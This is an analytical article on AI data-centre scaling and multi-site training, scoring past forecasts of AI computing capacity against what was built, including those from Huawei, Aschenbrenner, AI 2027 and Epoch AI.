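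Nvidia has tested the idea on a smaller scale. It trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart, with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds. Utilisation was 49%, compared with 51% at a single site. The software sent the gradients in small pieces and exchanged most of them while other work continued. This is good evidence that distance is manageable, but joining two sites is much easier than joining 23.

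Sites can also exchange updates less often, each training its own copy of the model for many steps before they combine their changes. If Epoch AI's hypothetical sites exchanged updates every 100 batches and still allowed 5% of the time for exchanges, they would need links of about 50 terabits a second instead of 6 petabits. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

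Small developers have used such methods to train models over ordinary internet connections. 0G, a company that works on the technique, describes a short test, of 4,000 steps, with a 107-billion-parameter model over a simulated connection of 1 gigabit a second. In a separate project, more than 70 contributors trained a 72-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such projects use about 20 times more computing each year but are unlikely to match the leading developers this decade.

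The leading developers use dedicated links instead. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* reports that Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The sites are about 1,100 km apart, so a message takes at least 6 milliseconds each way. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that support a single training job. The company also uses the network to move different kinds of work between sites, so the link alone isn't evidence of how often one job runs across both.

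Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports that Google had already trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. It also quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. That is about 25 times the cost of Epoch AI's hypothetical network, though some of the fibre may be for Microsoft's ordinary cloud traffic.

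### Work that doesn't need one large machine

Many uses of a large site don't require all its chips to work together. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up about 1 terabyte, and a rack at Fairwater has over 14 terabytes of memory, so a single rack can hold the model and serve its own users. If it fails, the other racks keep running. An operator can serve more people by adding racks at any site, without high-speed connections between them.

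The same is true of smaller training runs. Lee calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs each month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025). Researchers can also use a large site to test many ideas at once, each on a small part of the cluster.

Even a single model's training increasingly includes work that is easy to spread out. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks, and the developer uses the results to improve the model. The copies can work independently for long periods before sending back their attempts and receiving updated parameters. Developers also use models to write training data, which requires even less coordination. Epoch AI expects these two kinds of work to take up much of the computing in a future 10 GW run. Its example instead assumes ordinary training throughout, which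 makes it close to a worst case for the network.

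## How past projections compare with what was built

Forecasters have predicted the size of large computers for decades, and many of the dates they named have now passed. Scoring a forecast requires its date, quantity and unit. The error can be expressed as a ratio (the outcome divided by the forecast) or a length of time (how early or late the forecast amount arrived).

### Exascale and zettascale

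The fastest machine on the Top500 list passed 1 teraFLOP/s in 1997 and 1 petaFLOP/s in 2008. At that pace, the next thousandfold gain, to 1 exaFLOP/s, would have come in 2019, and around 2010 many supercomputing researchers expected it by about 2018. The fastest machine in 2018, Summit, ran at only about 0.14 exaFLOP/s. The American machine Frontier was the first on the list to reach 1 exaFLOP/s, in 2022, about four years later than expected. A Chinese machine, Sunway OceanLight, probably passed that speed in 2021, but its owners never submitted a result.

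Power explains part of the delay. American planners wanted an exascale machine to draw about 20 MW, so they had to wait for more efficient chips. Frontier drew 21 MW in its record run. AI companies have not accepted such a limit, and Colossus 2 has about 60 times as much IT power as Frontier.

The forecast was for 64-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues put Summit's performance at 3.5 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so by that measure exascale computing arrived on time.

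The same ambiguity makes Intel's next target hard to judge. In 2021 the company set a goal of zettascale computing by 2027. ServeTheHome's *2025 ZettaFLOPS Scale Compute as Oracle Looks to Operate Hundreds of Thousands* attributes a target of 2026–2027 to Raja Koduri, who then led Intel's accelerated computing work. The table shows how many Nvidia GB200 GPUs provide 1 zettaFLOP/s at each precision, and when a single site first reached that capacity with chips of any kind.

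| Number format | GB200 GPUs needed | First site to reach 1 zettaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 50,000 | Abilene's first building, by September 2025 at the latest |
| 8-bit, dense | 200,000 | New Carlisle, March 2026 |
| 16-bit, dense | 400,000 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
| 64-bit | 25 million | None |

When supercomputing researchers described a machine's speed in 2021, they normally meant its speed in 64-bit arithmetic. The fastest conventional machines now reach only one to three exaFLOP/s by that measure, which is at least 300 times too slow to meet the goal, with a year left. Other companies met the goal more than a year early if speed is measured the way AI developers measure it.

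### Cisco and Huawei

Cisco, which makes network equipment, published a yearly forecast called the Global Cloud Index until 2018. It covered data traffic and the number of large data centres, but not computing speed. In 2011 Cisco predicted that data-centre traffic would reach 4.8 zettabytes (4.8 × 10^21 bytes) in 2015, and it later estimated the actual figure at 4.7. Its forecast for the cloud's share of that traffic was much less accurate. Cisco predicted 1.6 zettabytes and later estimated 3.9, or 2.4 times as much, though changes in definition may account for some of the difference. Both later estimates come from Cisco's own model, so they are not an independent check on its forecasts.

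In 2016, Cisco predicted that there would be 485 hyperscale data centres by the end of 2020. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counted 597, about 1.2 times the forecast.

Huawei made a much longer forecast in 2021. Huawei's *Computing 2030* predicts that the world's AI computing power will grow 500-fold to more than 100 zettaFLOP/s by 2030, and that general computing will grow tenfold to 3.3 zettaFLOP/s. The summary of the forecast gives no precision. Sixteen bits is the likeliest reading, because the main AI chip of 2020, Nvidia's V100, ran fastest at 16 bits. An H100 reaches about 0.99 petaFLOP/s at that precision, so the forecast amounts to:

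100 × 10^21 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 101 million H100e

If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies' total purchases will pass 101 million H100e in the second half of 2027. If installation takes three months, that much capacity would be running worldwide around the end of 2027, about three years earlier than Huawei projected. If Huawei meant 8-bit speed, the target is 51 million H100e, which companies will have bought by about the end of 2026.

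Huawei's forecast looks far too low even if growth slows. It forecast a 500-fold increase in ten years, or 1.9 times a year. From its implied starting point of 0.2 zettaFLOP/s in 2020, the total had already grown about 100-fold by the end of 2025, or 2.5 times a year. If that trend continued, companies would have bought about 21 times the 16-bit target by the end of 2030. If spending levelled off after 2027, they would have bought about 480 million H100e by then, nearly five times the target.

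### Aschenbrenner's cluster timeline

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the best-known forecasts of AI infrastructure in *Situational Awareness*. Section IIIa, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4 and projects a tenfold increase in size every two years. Aschenbrenner called the figures rough.

| Year | Forecast for the largest training cluster | Largest site | Computing, outcome ÷ forecast |
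|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e, 100 MW | Colossus 1: 100,000 H100e, about 150 MW | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.475 million H100e, 1.5–1.7 GW | 1.5 |
| 2028 | 10 million H100e, 10 GW | Stargate New Mexico (planned): 5.1 million H100e, about 2.3 GW | 0.5 |
| 2030 | 100 million H100e, 100 GW | – | – |

The forecast for 2026 was almost exactly right for the middle of the year, as the largest site passed 1 million H100e in mid-June. But the forecast named only a year, and capacity changed a lot within it. The largest site had 471,000 H100e in January, less than half the forecast, and about one and a half times the forecast by late November.

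How accurate a projection appears can also depend on when it is checked, because the data improve. In early 2025 the largest known cluster was Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips. Aschenbrenner's growth rate implies about 300,000 H100e by the middle of that year, so his forecast would have looked too high. Epoch AI has since found that New Carlisle reached 300,000 in June 2025.

Aschenbrenner's 2028 forecast will probably be too high for any one site, especially for power. He assumed 1 kW per H100e throughout and expected only limited efficiency gains. Colossus 2 uses close to that much once cooling is included, but Epoch AI's estimates for New Mexico imply about 340 watts of IT power per H100e.

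Aschenbrenner also forecast totals for the industry. He correctly predicted that 5–10 million H100e would ship in 2024, when companies bought about 5.3 million. For 2026 he predicted "10s of millions", and sales are on course for about 33 million. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026. The hyperscalers alone are spending about $777 billion that year, though not all of it is on AI.

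Some of the less numerical predictions have also held up. Aschenbrenner argued that natural gas was the quickest way to power such clusters in the United States, and Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion. Aschenbrenner also repeated a rumour of a cluster of 1.4 million H100e in Kuwait. That figure is close to the size of the largest site in 2026, but the five largest known sites are all in the United States.

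### AI 2027's forecast of the world stock

AI 2027's compute forecast appeared in April 2025, so there has been less time to test it. It projected 18 million H100e for the end of that year, about 11% below the 20.2 million that companies had bought by then.

The forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million chips. How it compares so far depends on whether chips are counted when they are bought or when they start running. On the current trend, companies will have bought about 53 million by then, a third more than forecast. The site data suggest that only 30 to 37 million were running in late November, slightly fewer than forecast, but the uncertainty in that estimate is much larger than the shortfall.

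In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that global AI computing power had grown to around 20 million H100e. That figure included only what had been sold by the end of 2025, so it can't be compared directly with AI 2027's projection of about 24 million for May 2026.

The power forecast was less accurate. AI 2027 projected 15 GW for the end of 2025, half of Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW. Epoch AI's estimate implies about 1,500 watts per H100e sold, compared with about 830 in AI 2027's figures. Part of the gap may come from different allowances for cooling and other equipment.

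Hardware has kept closer to the AI 2027 scenario's schedule than AI progress as a whole has. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, finds that overall progress ran at 58–66% of the forecast pace.

### The trend line to 2030

Pilz and colleagues projected 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits for the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030, with growth of 2.5 times a year. Late November 2026 is 43 months before that, so the same line gives:

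2 × 10^22 ÷ 2.5^(43/12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s

At 16 bits, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 comes to:

1.475 million × 0.99 × 10^15 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The largest site has about twice the projected performance. The projection doesn't reach that level until August 2027, so the site is about nine months ahead of it.

Part of this lead exists only because Pilz and colleagues left out a quarter of a year's growth and rounded the result. Projecting from Colossus in March 2025 instead gives 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s for November 2026, which reduces the lead to a factor of 1.6. Using the growth rate for company-owned systems, 2.7 times a year, reduces it to a factor of 1.4, or about four months.

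Their projection for June 2026 can be compared with Colossus 2 in mid-June, for which SpaceX's filing gives a chip count. Epoch AI put the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion, of which about $24.5 billion would be hardware if hardware made up its usual share.

| Quantity | Projection for June 2026 | Colossus 2 | Outcome ÷ projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 2.2 |
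| AI chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | 1.5 |
| Facility power | 600 MW | 1.1–1.3 GW | 1.9–2.2 |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $24.5 billion | 1.8 |

SpaceXAI beat the projection by buying about 1.5 times as many chips as expected, each about 1.5 times as fast. It also spent much more money and used much more power, so the result doesn't show that computing was cheaper or more efficient than expected.

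The biggest doubt about this comparison is whether Colossus 2 is one machine. Pilz and colleagues excluded 36 systems from their analysis because they were not clearly single clusters. SpaceX's filing describes the first two phases as separate clusters, and Epoch AI lists three companies as users of the site. If the 220,000 GPUs of the third phase form the largest cluster, that cluster has 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, almost exactly the projection for June.

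The number of chips is also uncertain. State of AI's *Compute Index* counts 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, based on a post by the company's chief executive. These would equal 1.39 million H100e, or 1.8 times the projection traced back from 2030. The company has announced another 440,000 GPUs, due in September and November, which the index does not count as deployed. If all the GPUs were running, the site would have about 2.5 million H100e, more than three times the projected performance.

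The lead will probably shrink over the next year. The line reaches about 1.9 million H100e by November 2027, and Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Cedar Rapids, with 2.25 million.

### Five sites and the 1 GW mark

Projections for individual sites can be checked much sooner. In November 2025 Epoch AI named five American sites that would probably reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. Its newer estimates are mostly of IT power, so they must be multiplied by its usual peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4 to get facility power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Meta Prometheus* give the outcomes for three of the sites. The table gives a range where it is unclear which PUE applies.

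| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.09 GW in late March 2026 | 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.1–1.3 GW in mid-June 2026 | 4 months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | 0.76–0.89 GW in mid-June 2026, with no more growth projected | 11–24% too small |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.81–0.95 GW at the end of November 2026; 1 GW due between January and July 2027 | 8–14 months late |
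| Abilene | July 2026 | 1.18 GW in early November 2026 | about 4 months late |

None of the five sites met its projected date, and the typical delay was about four months. Even so, the five together had about 5.5 to 6 GW at the end of November, more than the 5 GW forecast for July. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had grown well past 1 GW by then, which made up for the shortfalls at the other sites.

The same forecast was very accurate about the size of the largest site. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100 equivalents, and the site has about 5% more. xAI had planned to build the first gigawatt in 12 months, but it took about 15 and a half.

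Epoch AI also expected two much larger sites, each with about 5 million H100e when complete. It expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin to open in March 2026 and the rest by September 2027. The first building opened in April 2026, a month late. Epoch AI now expects the site to be finished in May 2028, eight months later than it first projected, with 4.53 million H100e. It expected the first phase of Hyperion to open in January 2028 and gave no completion date. It now expects Hyperion to have 2.84 million H100e at the end of 2028, almost a year late, and 5.24 million a year after that. The planned sizes have changed little, but both sites could be delayed further.

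### Checking a forecast against its own source

In June 2026 Epoch AI published projected dates and capacities for many more sites. It projected that six of them would reach a new capacity level by mid-November, and those projections can be compared with its later estimates.

| Site | June projection | Later estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e by 1 July | 1.11 million in mid-June | 2 weeks early |
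| New Carlisle | 820,000 by 21 June | 818,000 on 19 October | 4 months late |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million by 1 October | 770,000 at the end of November; 989,000 due in July 2027 | about 9 months late |
| Lake Mariner, New York | 270,000 by 31 October | 293,000 on 31 October | On time |
| Abilene | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.02 million on 1 November | On time |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by 15 November | Not among the five largest sites in late November, so no more than 769,000 | Missed |

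Two of the sites were supposedly on time to the day, but that may only reflect how Epoch AI compiles its list of changes. It generates the list automatically from its dataset, so a projected capacity can become the current one when its date arrives. At Abilene, Oracle confirmed in September that six of the eight buildings were ready. Oracle had given no date for the last two, and Epoch AI estimated one from how long an earlier building had taken. The estimate may well be right, but it is not an independent observation.

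In June, Epoch AI recorded Prometheus as the world's largest site, with 760,000 H100e in late May. Infrared drone video from the end of August then showed that only four of a group of six tent-like buildings were running. Epoch AI now estimates that Prometheus had 419,000 H100e in May, which makes New Carlisle the largest site at that time, with 686,000. The first estimate for Prometheus was 1.8 times the revised one, a larger error than in most of the forecasts in this comparison.

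Estimates of a site's computing capacity can also change when estimates of its power barely change. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its figure for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after revising its estimate of which types of chip the site held. Its estimate of the site's power fell by only 1%, from 199 to 197 MW. A forecast of a site's power is therefore easier to check than a forecast of its computing capacity, though less useful for predicting what AI developers can do.

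### Why trend lines ran low while site dates ran late

The AI trend forecasts were mostly too low, yet nearly all the sites with a clear outcome opened late. Both can be true because the trend forecasts concern the record, which depends on whichever company builds fastest. If five companies each plan a site that would break the record, four can fall behind schedule without slowing the record's growth. A forecast for a named site, however, is wrong if that site opens late.

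Comparing growth rates puts forecasts with different starting dates on the same footing:

| Forecast | Period checked | Growth forecast, per year | Actual growth, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale by 2018 (fastest supercomputer) | 2010–2018 | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Huawei (world AI computing) | 2020–2025 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Aschenbrenner (largest cluster) | September 2024 – November 2026 | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
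| AI 2027 (world stock) | March–December 2025 | 2.25 times | 2.5 times |
| Pilz and colleagues (leading system) | March 2025 – November 2026 | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |

Small errors in the growth rate compound over time. The difference between growth of 2.5 and 3.3 times a year produces a 1.6-fold error after 20 months, and would produce a fourfold error after five years. The exascale forecast was off by a factor of seven after eight years, although its growth rate was only about a quarter too high.

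For the largest site, forecasts that added up construction projects were more accurate than an extended trend, at least over one year. Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast for 2026 was within about 5% of the outcome, while the trend from Pilz and colleagues was 40–50% too low. Over two years or more, site forecasts lose much of that advantage. Hyperion's first large phase has slipped by almost a year, and changing a guess about chips lowered the projected capacity of Cedar Rapids by 39%. Site forecasts also leave out sites that nobody has started yet.

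These patterns rest on very few cases. Colossus 2 alone determines the 2026 scores for both Aschenbrenner and Pilz and colleagues. Without it, the largest site would be Abilene, with 1.02 million H100e. Aschenbrenner's forecast would then be almost exactly right, and the largest site would be about 1.35 times the Pilz line instead of 2 times, or 1.1 times when reading forward from March 2025. The five sites in the November forecast were among the most closely watched in the world, so their delays may not be typical.

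Another problem is choosing forecasts after their outcomes are known. People still discuss Aschenbrenner's timeline partly because it turned out well, while many failed forecasts from 2024 have been forgotten. Scores also depend on the scoring method. AI Futures Project got its figure of 58–66% by averaging across categories of prediction, but scoring predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group reports both results but considers the second method worse.

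All the AI results also come from a period of rapid growth. The hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70% a year between 2024 and 2026, and almost any forecast that assumed slower growth would have been too low. Of the forecasts in the table, only the exascale one covers a period in which growth slowed, and it was too high.
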